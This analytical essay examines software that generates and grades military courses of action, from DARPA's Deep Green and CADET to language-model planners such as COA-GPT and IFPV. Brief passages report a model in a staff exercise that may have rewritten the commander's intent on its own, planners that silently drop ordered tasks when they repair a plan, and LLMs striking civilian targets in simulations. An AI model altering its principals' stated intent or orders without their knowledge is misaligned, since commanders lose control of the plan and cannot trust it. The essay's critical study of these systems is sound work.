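One reason, according to the solicitation, is that leaders from the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." Even so, DARPA wanted both the commander and the computer to generate options in the long term. It planned a few modest projects on automatic generation, starting with "clever mutations" of options that humans had drawn, and hoped to add the results to Commander's Associate in later phases. Goldman and colleagues turned this into a requirement for an Automated Option Generator, guided by the commander's COA and intent.

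There are strong reasons to let people draw up the options. A commander choosing a COA must consider how it fits the superior commander's overall strategy, much of which may never have been entered in the computer. The officer who draws an option also knows what each part of it is for. In the counterattack, the 90-minute delay gives the tanks time to get into position. Without a record of why the delay mattered, a program might produce a mutation with a 60-minute delay that reduced the delaying companies' losses but ruined the plan.

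The main argument for having a machine generate options is the staff's lack of time. Surdu observed that staffs traditionally prepare only one or two COAs with a few branches, because humans cannot keep many more futures in mind. Deep Green would produce hundreds of futures and then prompt the staff for options whenever a bad one was becoming more likely. Most of those prompts would come during battle, when the staff had the least time to respond. DARPA also expected the system to reduce the number of staff officers in an operations center, which would leave fewer people to think of options.

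Automatic generation is easiest to defend when it supplies enemy COAs, a use that Goldman and colleagues also mention. Nobody on the commander's side has to carry these out, so it matters less whether officers would have chosen them. They would also fill some of the gaps that make the likelihoods unreliable. Mutations of friendly COAs can help in a similar way if the software uses them only to widen the range of futures, as the solicitation first describes. If the software offers them to the commander as options, it is generating COAs for the same purpose as FOX-GA.

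DARPA also wanted the software to work out the commander's intent. Surdu told AFCEA that Commander's Associate would deduce it from sketches and speech in the future. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), a document supporting the agency's budget request, later listed this among the things that Deep Green "will automatically" do.

The intent that the software infers could affect every later step. Suppose a commander draws an arrow sending a company to the southern bridge, meaning to keep it open for a counterattack, but the software infers that the company is there to stop the enemy from crossing. It will then give a high value to futures in which the bridge is destroyed, and an option generator using the same inference might suggest blowing it up. The commander would notice that suggestion, but the inflated values would be harder to spot because they would look like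 a finding about the battle rather than the result of a misread drawing. Commander's Associate could have shown its inference to the commander for correction, but this would have added a step to an interface that DARPA wanted to be as quick as drawing on paper.

### The targets and the contracts

In the first phase, Deep Green had to analyze three friendly and three enemy options and present the results in less than 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, the limit was to fall to three minutes. Each phase would last about a year and include two tests about six months apart.

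Three options for each side give nine pairings. A staff would need 90 to 135 minutes to wargame them by hand, based on Hayes and Schlabach's estimate of 10 to 15 minutes per pairing. The first target therefore required a speed at least three times that of a staff, and the last required at least 30 times. These targets don't measure how realistic the futures are.

DARPA hired two main contractors, BAE Systems and SAIC, to develop full versions of the system. Defense Industry Daily lists contracts of $5.2 million and $6.6 million, and says a separate company, Applied Research Associates, was to run the tests. SAIC subcontracted some of the work. In June 2008, Charles River Analytics got a subcontract for an interface that would let commanders view large numbers of possible outcomes.

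USC Information Sciences Institute, another subcontractor, tested its ideas in a simple computer game. Its paper *Beyond Chess* explains that the name Deep Green alludes to Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, but that chess is a poor model for a battlefield, where units move continuously and commanders see only part of it. Paul Cohen and Yu-Han Chang built a search program that jumps ahead to the next moment when a decision is needed, such as when two units get in each other's way.

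In their game, Arena War, the player enters a plan and the opponents' probable actions. The program generates new futures graphs at fixed intervals, warns of critical threats, and ranks the possible next actions. Cohen said the program played "a mean game". But every player in Arena War has the same obvious purpose, to be the last one standing, so success in the game is little evidence that the program could have judged futures against a commander's intent. The institute's researchers acknowledged that many problems remained.

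### What the budget documents show

DARPA's annual budget documents are the best public record of what happened next. By the end of fiscal year 2009, the contractors had developed sketching and speech tools, fast models for generating futures, and a way to evaluate those futures automatically. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), they joined the major components into an initial prototype in fiscal year 2010 and added air defense, intelligence and military engineering. Military operators also used the system in simulated evaluation exercises.

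The two documents also show the program getting smaller and running late:

| Fiscal year | Budget document of February 2010 | Budget document of February 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $10.9 million | – |
| 2010 | $19.3 million | $15.8 million |
| 2011 | $17.7 million | $13.7 million |
| 2012 | – | $4.2 million |

In 2010, DARPA planned to test Deep Green the following year in exercises against a live, intelligent enemy, and to finish moving the technology into the Army's command systems. A year later, it had postponed both until fiscal year 2012, the year with the smallest budget. Work on counterinsurgency had also slipped by a year.

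DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the evaluation exercises. There are no public figures for how much warning Crystal Ball gave, how well its likelihoods matched events, or whether Blitzkrieg met the 30-minute target. Pratt and colleagues wrote their paper while the work was still under way, and it contains no test results. No one seems to have described a working Automated Option Generator either, so it is unclear whether DARPA's contractors built one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the central idea, a futures graph kept up to date during a battle, helped a commander.

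### Sketch-Thru-Plan

Adapx had supplied speech and sketch technology to both BAE Systems and SAIC, and DARPA gave the company its own contract for the third phase, Army Technology reported. Under that contract, Adapx developed the Sketch-Thru-Plan (STP) interface from 2009 to 2011.

With STP, an officer draws a point, line or area on a digital map while saying what it is, for example "hostile mechanized infantry platoon". The program recognizes more than 4,000 configurations of symbols and more than 150 kinds of task. It uses the speech to correct its reading of the drawing, and the drawing to correct its reading of the speech. If the officer has drawn three objects, for instance, the word was probably "boats", not "boat".

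STP also suggests tasks. If a supply unit and a main supply route are both on the map, the program proposes that the unit will deliver supplies along that route, and the officer accepts the suggestion by ticking a box. STP puts the accepted tasks into a synchronization matrix and can turn them into a draft operations order. Its developers did not try to make it plan automatically or recognize the officer's overall plan. It infers what a unit might be doing, which a person confirms, but it does not infer the commander's intent or consider the reason for the task.

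Speed was the main advantage over the Army's existing system, Command Post of the Future. An experienced user of that system needed 11 steps and about a minute to assign a unit a patrol along a given route at given times. With an earlier speech-and-sketch interface by some of the same researchers, the same task took six seconds. At those rates, entering a COA with 20 such tasks would take two minutes instead of 20. Without such an interface, a three-minute analysis would have saved little time overall.

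The military ran several evaluations:

- In 2008, an outside evaluator tested recognition of 172 symbols. From the drawing alone, Adapx's software put the correct symbol first 73% of the time, against 57% for the next-best program in Deep Green. With speech added, the figure was 96%.
- In noisy Army vehicles and in a laboratory that played back the noise, the software understood 93% to 95% of about 220 commands.
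- Between 2011 and 2013, 126 soldiers from four divisions tried STP after 30 minutes of training. They rated it above the systems they had used before in every area on the questionnaire.
- In January 2013, 12 experienced users of Command Post of the Future entered the same COA sketch in both systems. They placed the symbols 235% faster with STP.
- A team of expert planners used STP to prepare a military exercise while another team used PowerPoint. Afterwards, the PowerPoint team asked to have STP for future exercises.

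Speech made enough difference to matter in practice. A sketch with 50 symbols would need about two corrections at 96% accuracy, but 13 or 14 at 73%. The 2013 comparison is also convincing, though small, because the participants already knew the older system well and had only half an hour's training on the new one. However, the developers provided that training. The soldiers were also copying a COA they had been given, so the study measured how fast they could enter a plan, not whether they came up with a better one.

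STP then went to an Army intelligence experimentation group, the Army's Simulation and Training Technology Center, and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, where staff used it to create plans for exercises and feed them into simulators. The Army office responsible for command systems was considering it for wider use. STP's developers found that the military took years of demonstrations to accept it, partly because the Pentagon fixes the budgets of its main programs years in advance, so a new technology has to displace something already funded.

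## Giving the guidance to a language model as text

The earlier planning aids needed somebody to turn the commander's guidance into labels, scores or rules. A large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to reply to a written prompt, can take the guidance in the commander's own words. A staff can paste an operation order into the prompt, including the paragraph on intent, and ask for a course of action.

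Simulators can't run a plan written in ordinary prose, so developers have built further steps around the model:

1. Put the order, the intent, the map data and the list of forces into a prompt.
2. Have the model write one or more COAs.
3. Convert each COA into a format that software can check.
4. Run it in a simulation.
5. Revise it in response to an officer's comments or to errors that the software has found.

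### COA-GPT

The Army Research Laboratory, which funded FOX-GA in the 1990s, was early to try this method. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system built on two versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

One part of their prompt is the same for every mission. It gives the model the role of a commander's assistant, lists some forms of maneuver and basic tasks from doctrine, and provides a template for the answer. In the template, each COA has a name, an overview of the strategy, and one command for every friendly unit. The other part of the prompt describes the mission, the terrain, and the type and position of every unit on both sides.

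In the test scenario, TigerClaw, the mission is to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces, and seize an objective called Lion East. Goecks and Waytowich describe the resulting courses of action as aligned with the commander's intent, but their prompt lists these tasks without stating a purpose.

The template allows only two commands. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. One sample COA has mechanized infantry providing covering fire, which neither command can express. An officer could write a subtle intent into the prompt, and the model could discuss it intelligently in the overview, but the simulator would still receive only moves and attacks.

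The printed template also contains mistakes. It uses a movement command that is not one of the two, and it gives an aviation unit a command containing another unit's number. An ordinary program would probably have rejected both, but GPT-4 still produced usable commands. This tolerance helps when a tired officer has written the order, but if two instructions contradict each other, the officer may never learn which one the model followed.

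Once the model has written a COA, the software draws it on a map and the officer types comments. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second assigned the scout unit to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Both comments are what Ryan calls intentions. Someone who knew the scenario wrote them, so any improvement in the score partly reflects that person's tactics.

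The battles took place in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. The enemy defended fixed positions at the crossings, except for one aviation unit on a set patrol. Without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods that had learned the scenario by practice. One of those methods had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT needed seconds. Adding a satellite image lowered the score without comments to about the level of those methods. The comments raised the scores, and the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert.

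The result is impressive for its time because the expert controlled the units throughout the battle, whereas COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start. Each version generated only five COAs, though. The researchers ran each one ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs mainly tested five plans.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the scoring formula does little to discourage this. It adds 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts 10 for each friendly unit that is lost or retreats across a bridge. A unit that crosses and is wiped out without destroying an enemy unit scores 0, the same as a unit that never moved. As Goecks and Waytowich describe the formula, it gives no points for seizing Lion East, the final task in the mission.

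In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin. According to the laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), program manager Amar Marathe considers communicating intent clearly to machines across a dispersed team a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory has added an interface that lets leaders draw on a shared map, much as Sketch-Thru-Plan did. As with the earlier sketches, leaders will still have to give the reason for a task in text.

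### IFPV: four agents and an enemy that predicts

In May 2026 researchers at Zhengzhou University in China published a more elaborate system. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, argue that a single model asked for a complete plan tends to write something that sounds coherent but breaks physical limits, such as the range of a weapon. They divide the work among four agents, each with its own role:

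- **Pathfinder** proposes several routes, judged by how well they fit the commander's intent and avoid threats.
- **Analyst** runs a quick forecast for each route, estimating the chance of success, the losses and the time.
- **Planner** chooses among the routes and writes a timed list of actions for every aircraft.
- **Validator** checks the list against fixed rules. If it finds a violation, it returns the details to Planner for repair.

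CADET left such faults for an officer to fix. Automatic repair saves time, but it can change something the commander cared about. Suppose a fighter doesn't have enough missiles to suppress two air-defense batteries. The planner might drop the second attack, and the plan would pass the check even if the commander had ordered that attack to protect another formation.

The finished plan goes into a two-dimensional simulation in which bombers and fighters attack a command center surrounded by air defenses. Hits are less likely at long range, and batteries under attack by fighters fire more slowly and less accurately. The attackers follow their plan without adapting, so the test measures only the plan.

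The enemy adapts by predicting where the aircraft will go next, then positioning its defenses and directing its fire accordingly. It makes these predictions with a smaller language model, which Huang and colleagues trained on recorded simulations, giving errors about the bombers more weight than errors about the fighters. The average success rate of seven sample plans was 71% when the enemy did not use the predictions and 60% when it did.

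Testing plans against a badly chosen enemy can be worse than testing them against a simple one. When the researchers trained the predictor without the extra weight on bombers, one plan's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, perhaps because decoys drew the enemy's attention. In the easier scenario, plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 59% of the time against the simple rule-based enemy but every time when the general-purpose model GLM-5 ran the enemy, so a staff that tested its options against GLM-5 would have been far too confident in them.

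The paper's main claims are a 19.4% improvement in mission success and a 41.7% reduction in operational cost compared with a single model writing the plan in one step. They come from these results:

| Measure | Single model | IFPV's full planner | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 72% | 86% | +19.4% |
| Average aircraft losses | 2.28 | 1.33 | −41.7% |
| Missiles launched | 12.0 | 9.8 | −18% |

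The success rate therefore rose by 14 percentage points. "Cost" here means aircraft losses. Both sets of plans faced the simple enemy, which Huang and colleagues chose to reduce random variation. They do not report how the single model performed against the predictive enemy.

Against the predictive enemy, IFPV's plans succeeded 61% of the time across the easy and difficult scenarios. Planning alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 49% of the time and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 3%. The choice of model therefore made more difference than switching from the best single model to IFPV. Adding agents did not always help, since the system without Pathfinder succeeded only 65% of the time against the simple enemy, less often than the single model.

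"Success" means that the attackers destroyed the command center. The overall quality score subtracts losses, ammunition use and deviation from the planned route. It does not include fidelity to the commander's intent, and Huang and colleagues do not measure that separately. Pathfinder is supposed to judge how well each route fits the intent, but the paper has no results for that judgment. All the scenarios have the same kind of target, so a system that identified the target and ignored the rest of the intent could have scored just as well.

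Suppose the commander wanted the center destroyed to stop it from directing an attack at dawn. Destroying it at noon would be a failure, however few aircraft were lost. If the commander only needed the center silent for an hour, a plan that suppressed its defenses and jammed its radios might be better than one that destroyed it, but it would score as a failure.

Huang and colleagues also ranked seven plans by simulation and compared the result with rankings by human experts and a language model. The experts agreed with the simulation on five of the seven positions, and the language model agreed on three. Plan 7 came last in the simulation ranking, but a Plan 7 has the highest success rate against the predictive enemy, 73%, in a separate table in the paper. If the two tables refer to the same plans, the ranking depends heavily on something other than success.

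### Finding the intent in the order

Goecks and Waytowich typed in the mission themselves, but a real staff has to extract it from an order that may run to many pages. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design published in April, proposes using a language model for this step also.

In this design, the model finds the stated tasks in the order and the intent of the two commanders above the unit. For a brigade, those are the division and corps commanders, whose aims the brigade's purpose is meant to serve. The model also lists constraints, the desired end state and the implied tasks, which the order doesn't state but the mission requires. Live information about the enemy and terrain then updates the analysis.

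Park and colleagues think this step needs "the highest level of precision" in the process, because a mistake here makes every later step more likely to produce a flawed COA. Deep Green would have run the same risk by inferring the commander's intent from sketches and speech.

Park and colleagues' example contains a small slip of this kind. It lists the task as securing an objective and the purpose as ensuring that the forces behind can maneuver, but the mission statement joins the two with "and" instead of "in order to". This may only be a matter of translation. Still, a planner that took the statement literally would treat them as two tasks of equal rank. If holding the objective later blocked the road for the forces behind, the planner would have no basis for giving up the objective.

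Implied tasks are harder to extract than stated ones. Park and colleagues define them as tasks the commander identifies by judgment, so a model can extract them only by working out what the mission needs, which is itself planning.

The design also makes less use of the purpose in its later stages. To choose among COAs, the system compares their probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Whether that comparison reflects the two higher commanders' intent depends on how a programmer defines success. Park and colleagues do ask for explainable AI at every stage, so that the commander can see how the system arrived at each result. They have not tested the architecture they propose.

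### What text keeps and what it hides

No simple encoding captured the Marine battalion's mission at the river, which was to defeat the enemy or, failing that, delay him. A planner can put that mission into a prompt unchanged, along with guidance CADET had no label for, such as "keep the bridge intact if you can do it without heavy losses" or a warning that the corps commander dislikes night attacks.

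But the model still has to choose between the cautious COA and the bold one, which in effect means deciding how much a delay is worth compared with a victory. An officer can find and dispute that number in a scoring formula, but in a language model the trade-off is spread over billions of parameters. The officer can ask the model to explain its choice, but a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for it.

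The model also fills in whatever the guidance leaves out. CADET did this with default values, which an officer could look up and change. A language model's defaults come from its training and vary between products. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which three language models, all now old, made decisions for the countries involved. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. If a commander states no limit on civilian harm, the limit may depend on which product was bought.

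One safeguard would be to combine the two approaches by having the model restate the purpose in a fixed form, such as "Prevent, Red, controlling, Toofar Bridge", which the commander could correct before planning starts. This would catch a misreading of the order. It would not show that the purpose affected the plan, since a program can store a purpose correctly without using it, as Disciple-COA shows.

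A more direct test is to keep the task the same and change its purpose. If a unit must seize a bridge so that its own division can cross, the plan should protect the bridge. If the unit must seize the bridge to stop the enemy from crossing, blowing it up may be acceptable. Identical plans for both orders would suggest that the model had not used the purpose. Neither Goecks and Waytowich nor Huang and colleagues report a test like this.

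The test would need many repetitions, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day and got additional suggestions for no apparent reason. AFCEA reports that US Central Command had a similar problem when a fixed prompt did not produce consistently useful meeting summaries. An officer who changes one sentence of the guidance and gets a new COA can't tell from a single run whether the edit caused it.

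### What armed forces have announced

The best-known official project is Thunderforge, which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced in March 2025. Scale AI leads the work, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, and the first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The announcement, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), promised AI-assisted planning and decision support. The unit's statements quoted by Drinkall are more specific and include "draft operations plans and orders" and automated wargaming of COAs. The contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk also describes AI agents that "refine proposed courses of action".

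Thunderforge works at a much higher level than CADET or FOX-GA. Its uses include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theater (Defense One, 2025). At that level the purpose of a plan is partly political, and much of that purpose may never appear in an order. Refining a COA is also riskier than expanding one, because the software may change a part that the planner chose for an unstated reason.

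The Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* quotes Bob Stephenson, a senior official at the command, who expected Thunderforge to combine simulation with COA assessment. Scale AI wants its agents eventually to run thousands of simulations overnight to test COAs, an aim similar to Deep Green's. The company advertises 36% faster planning, though *Media Monitor* (2026) gives that figure for mission analysis alone.

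The US Air Force tried out machine-generated COAs in 2025 with Canadian and British officers. In an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) defines the goal as a sequence of actions that fits the commander's intent. But the published scores are for speed, viability and tactical validity, so a COA could score well and still achieve something the commander did not want.

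In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* emphasizes that commanders make every decision and that the software does not select or strike targets by itself. The release mostly concerns targeting, but the website of the Pentagon's chief AI office, CDAO, describes the network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Leaving decisions to commanders prevents unauthorized action, but it protects less well against options that all rest on the same misreading of their intent.

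Many staffs can also use general chatbots. The Army's lessons-learned center published guidance on two of them, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT (Pharathikoune, 2025, *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*). The Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its platform in August 2026 (Richards and Arrington, 2026, *The Machine Staff*). The French Army has built its own model for staff officers, called Berthier (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*).

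Some users have written their own safeguards. One set of instructions for Anthropic's model Claude, published by the military media service DVIDS, requires it to prompt the user for missing information, such as the level of command and the operation order, before it produces anything. Deep Green's designers wanted Commander's Associate to prompt users in a similar way when their drawings were unclear.

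In a staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, officers fed a model's summaries back into it as reference material for later work. By the third day it was projecting enemy objectives five days ahead. Its summaries averaged 20 pages and included an updated commander's intent. The update is harmless if the model only recorded changes the commander had made, but if the model made its own changes, the staff was planning from an intent the commander had not written, and the next summary could build on it.

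## Grading machine-made plans against staff-made ones

COA-GPT and IFPV got their scores in simulations, under formulas their own developers chose. CADET's developers had used a different method in the early 2000s, asking experienced officers to judge plans without telling them who or what had made each one.

### Nine judges and twenty packages

Kott and colleagues took five scenarios from recent Army exercises. All were brigade attacks, but the terrain, the forces and the enemy differed. For each scenario, they found the COA sketch given to the exercise staff and the synchronization matrix the staff had made from it by hand. CADET then expanded the same COAs into matrices, with no changes to its knowledge base for the test. A retired Army officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing each CADET matrix and changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries.

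The researchers worried that some judges might mark down anything that looked computer-made, so they prepared every matrix in two styles with the same content. They typed the staff's handwritten matrices into a spreadsheet, then made a second copy of each with standard terms, uniform abbreviations and no spelling mistakes. They also made a second copy of each CADET matrix, adding common spelling errors and inconsistent abbreviations. Five scenarios, two sources and two styles made 20 packages, each with a sketch, a COA statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

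The nine judges were Army and Marine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels still on active duty. Each graded four packages, which the researchers assigned at random, except that no judge received two from the same scenario. A judge gave each plan three grades:

- correctness and feasibility, from 1 to 10
- completeness and thoroughness, from 1 to 10
- a comparison with the plans the judge usually saw in the Army, from "much worse" to "much better"

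The instructions told judges that a 5 meant the typical quality of current practice.

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, add that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and tied one. CADET matched the staffs, but both averages are below 5, so the judges considered both sets of plans slightly below par.

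The disguise seems to have worked. Some judges complained that staff officers had wasted time on such detailed matrices, when CADET had produced them.

### How big a difference the test could miss

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET performed on par with the human staff because the difference was statistically insignificant. It was, but a test this small would have found most differences insignificant. Nine judges with four packages each made 36 gradings, or about 18 for each source. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is:

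2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.67

The 95% margin of error on the difference in scores is about 1.3 points, so CADET's plans could have been anywhere from 1.5 points worse than the staffs' to 1.1 points better. If the staffs' plans were one point better, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about one time in three.

Each judge gave three grades per plan, but these were not independent opinions, so they would narrow the margin only a little. The true margin may even be wider, because the 18 gradings for each source covered only five plans. If one scenario suited CADET's rules unusually well, adding more judges would not have revealed it.

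### What the disguises did

CADET looks better in the undisguised plans, where it averaged 4.4 and the staffs 3.9. Kott and colleagues do not state the averages for the disguised plans in their text, but they follow from the other figures if each group had about the same number of gradings:

- staff plans in the machine style: 2 × 4.4 − 3.9 = 4.9
- CADET plans in the human style: 2 × 4.2 − 4.4 = 4.0

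The paper gives four averages ranging from 3.9 to 5.0. The undisguised staff plans averaged 3.9, so the 5.0 must be the average for the disguised staff plans, which matches the calculated 4.9, allowing for rounding.

| Source of the plan | Human style | Machine style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The machine style seems to have raised the staffs' grades by 1.1 points and CADET's by 0.4. Kott and colleagues report no bias against computerized-looking plans, and these averages suggest the judges preferred them. This isn't surprising, since the "machine" style mainly meant consistent terms and correct spelling. The average effect, about 0.75 points, is within the margin of error and could be chance, but it is several times the gap between CADET and the staffs.

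CADET's neatness raised its score in the undisguised comparison. The staffs' plans scored 0.6 points higher than CADET's when both were in the neat style, and CADET's scored 0.1 points higher when both were in the untidy style. The overall averages are a fairer comparison because they include each source in both styles.

The disguises did not change the amount of detail, which probably lowered CADET's scores somewhat. Some judges strongly disliked its longer matrices. Kott and colleagues suggest that a synchronization matrix may work well only as shorthand for one's own thinking. But the judges had not made the staffs' matrices either, so the length more likely explains their dislike. A program could easily hide some of the detail.

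The retired officer's review also favored CADET. The officer changed only 2–3% of the entries, or 10 to 15 in a plan with 500, but those changes may have removed the worst mistakes. The staffs' plans went to the judges without a similar check, and the experiment included no unedited CADET plans to show how much the review mattered.

The second problem is that in a few cases the original COA statement had been lost, so the researchers reconstructed it from the sketch and the staff's finished matrix. If CADET used a reconstructed statement, its input may have included some of the staff's own work. Such a statement is also a poor record of purpose, because anyone who infers the purpose from a finished plan will find one that the plan serves.

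### Forty times faster

The time saving is the experiment's best-supported result, although Kott and colleagues overstate it. They had no records of how long the staffs had worked. People who had seen similar exercises estimated that each plan took four or five officers three or four hours, or about 16 person-hours. CADET took less than two minutes to run and the reviewer took about 20, for a total of roughly 0.4 person-hours.

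That is a fortyfold saving, though the paper calls it "almost two orders of magnitude", which would be nearly a hundredfold. A commander waiting for the plan, however, would get it only 8 to 11 times faster, in 22 minutes instead of three or four hours.

These figures leave out the time to enter the COA into CADET. Kott and colleagues argue that a modern headquarters would receive it in digital form. Experienced users of Command Post of the Future later managed to enter one task a minute. At that speed, entering 20 tasks manually would raise the total to 0.7 person-hours and reduce the saving to a factor of about 23. The staff would still have time to examine many more options.

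### What nobody asked the judges

None of the three grades measured whether the plan served the commander's purpose. The judges had the COA statement and could have lowered a grade if they noticed a conflict with it. But a judge grading feasibility and completeness might have given high marks to a plan that turned a feint into a battle, if the units in it were well supplied.

Humans had also written the high-level COA in every case, so the choices that matter most to a plan's purpose, such as where to attack and which unit makes the main effort, were the same in both plans. The experiment supports the claim that CADET could expand a COA about as well as a staff, within a wide margin of error. It provides no evidence that a program could choose a suitable COA, as FOX-GA and the language models try to do.

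### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force started comparing people with software that generates options, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and an Air Force team spend about two weeks writing tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Battle managers solve smaller and more urgent problems than planning a brigade attack.

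| Experiment | Task | Result without the software | Result with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Find possible actions against a target or other object | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, similar error rate |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 8 seconds for 10 options, similar accuracy |
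| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate complete COAs | About 19 minutes, 48% viable and tactically valid | Under one minute, 97% viable and tactically valid for the best tool |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that in the first experiment, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Using two scenarios prevented them from reusing remembered answers. But the software always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

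The second experiment produced far more options than anyone could check. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, so 300 options at that rate would include 90 invalid ones. Henley adds an untested projection that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%.

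The DASH-2 times and option counts in the table come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Claude warned that the machine's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software had chosen a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A mistake like this is easy to define and fix. It would be harder to write a rule against choosing a weapon that works perfectly but destroys something the commander wanted to keep.

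DASH-3 is the closest of the three to the CADET experiment because it compared whole COAs. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley gives 48% as the typical human result but 97% as the result for the best of seven teams' tools. Picking the best result exaggerates how well the tools did. If all seven had a true validity of 90% and the judges graded 30 COAs from each, the highest score would average about 97% by luck alone. Such luck can't explain the whole gap, since 90% would still be far above 48%, but an average for all seven tools would have been more informative.

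Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing so that its software could use them. This preparation came before the clock started, much like the unrecorded work of entering COAs into CADET.

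Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered some of it, whereas "the computer does not forget". Better recall is an advantage, but it does not show that the tools used the intent.

The official accounts omit who judged whether an option was valid and whether the judges knew which options came from machines. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing was a partner throughout and collected data on the operators in DASH-2. The accounts also do not define "viable" or "tactically valid". Ohlund's list of the factors the DASH-3 tools used (risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes) suggests that the terms refer to whether a COA could work. The number of COAs behind each percentage is missing, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error as they can for CADET.

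The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes new software that showed participants how they were performing with and without the companies' tools, but it gives no scores for the quality of the options. Ohlund wanted the experiments to move on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where operators must weigh trade-offs. The commander's purpose matters more in such problems because operators cannot choose between options on feasibility alone.

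### Grading one judgment at a time

Judges can also grade a plan by checking it for particular points. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test language models on mission analysis, the step before anyone develops a COA. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the mission analysis briefs. An AI judge then checked briefs written by 20 models against these requirements.

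Some of the requirements concern purpose. In one scenario, a US force must protect Cuban civilians while its staff also prepares plans for regime change, which the government has not approved. A brief passes one item only if it identifies the tension between these two aims and keeps them separate. Another item requires an explanation of how protecting civilians will weaken the regime. A brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and recommended publishing evidence of killings in another, but did not connect either to protecting civilians.

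The models met 58% of the requirements when a document stated the answer, but 33% when they had to infer it. They met 66% of the requirements on the higher headquarters' mission and intent, and 38% of those on identifying the decisions the commander would face later and the places to watch. The best model met 62% of all requirements.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by humans, since one would take a planning team a week or more, so nobody knows whether a staff would score above or below 62%. Four qualified planners graded the same 190 items, and their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They split two against two on 26 items. Since experts disagree even about narrow yes-or-no questions, the wide scatter in CADET's grades doesn't mean that its judges were careless.

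*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to grading a plan because it uses an AI judge to examine courses of action written by language models. But its expert-written requirements concern legal constraints, not the commander's purpose.

### A grading that would test purpose

A better experiment could combine CADET's disguised plans with MA-Bench's specific requirements. It would start with pairs of orders that differ only in purpose, such as the earlier ones to seize a bridge, either so that a battalion's own division can cross at dawn or to stop the enemy from crossing. The experiment would then have five steps:

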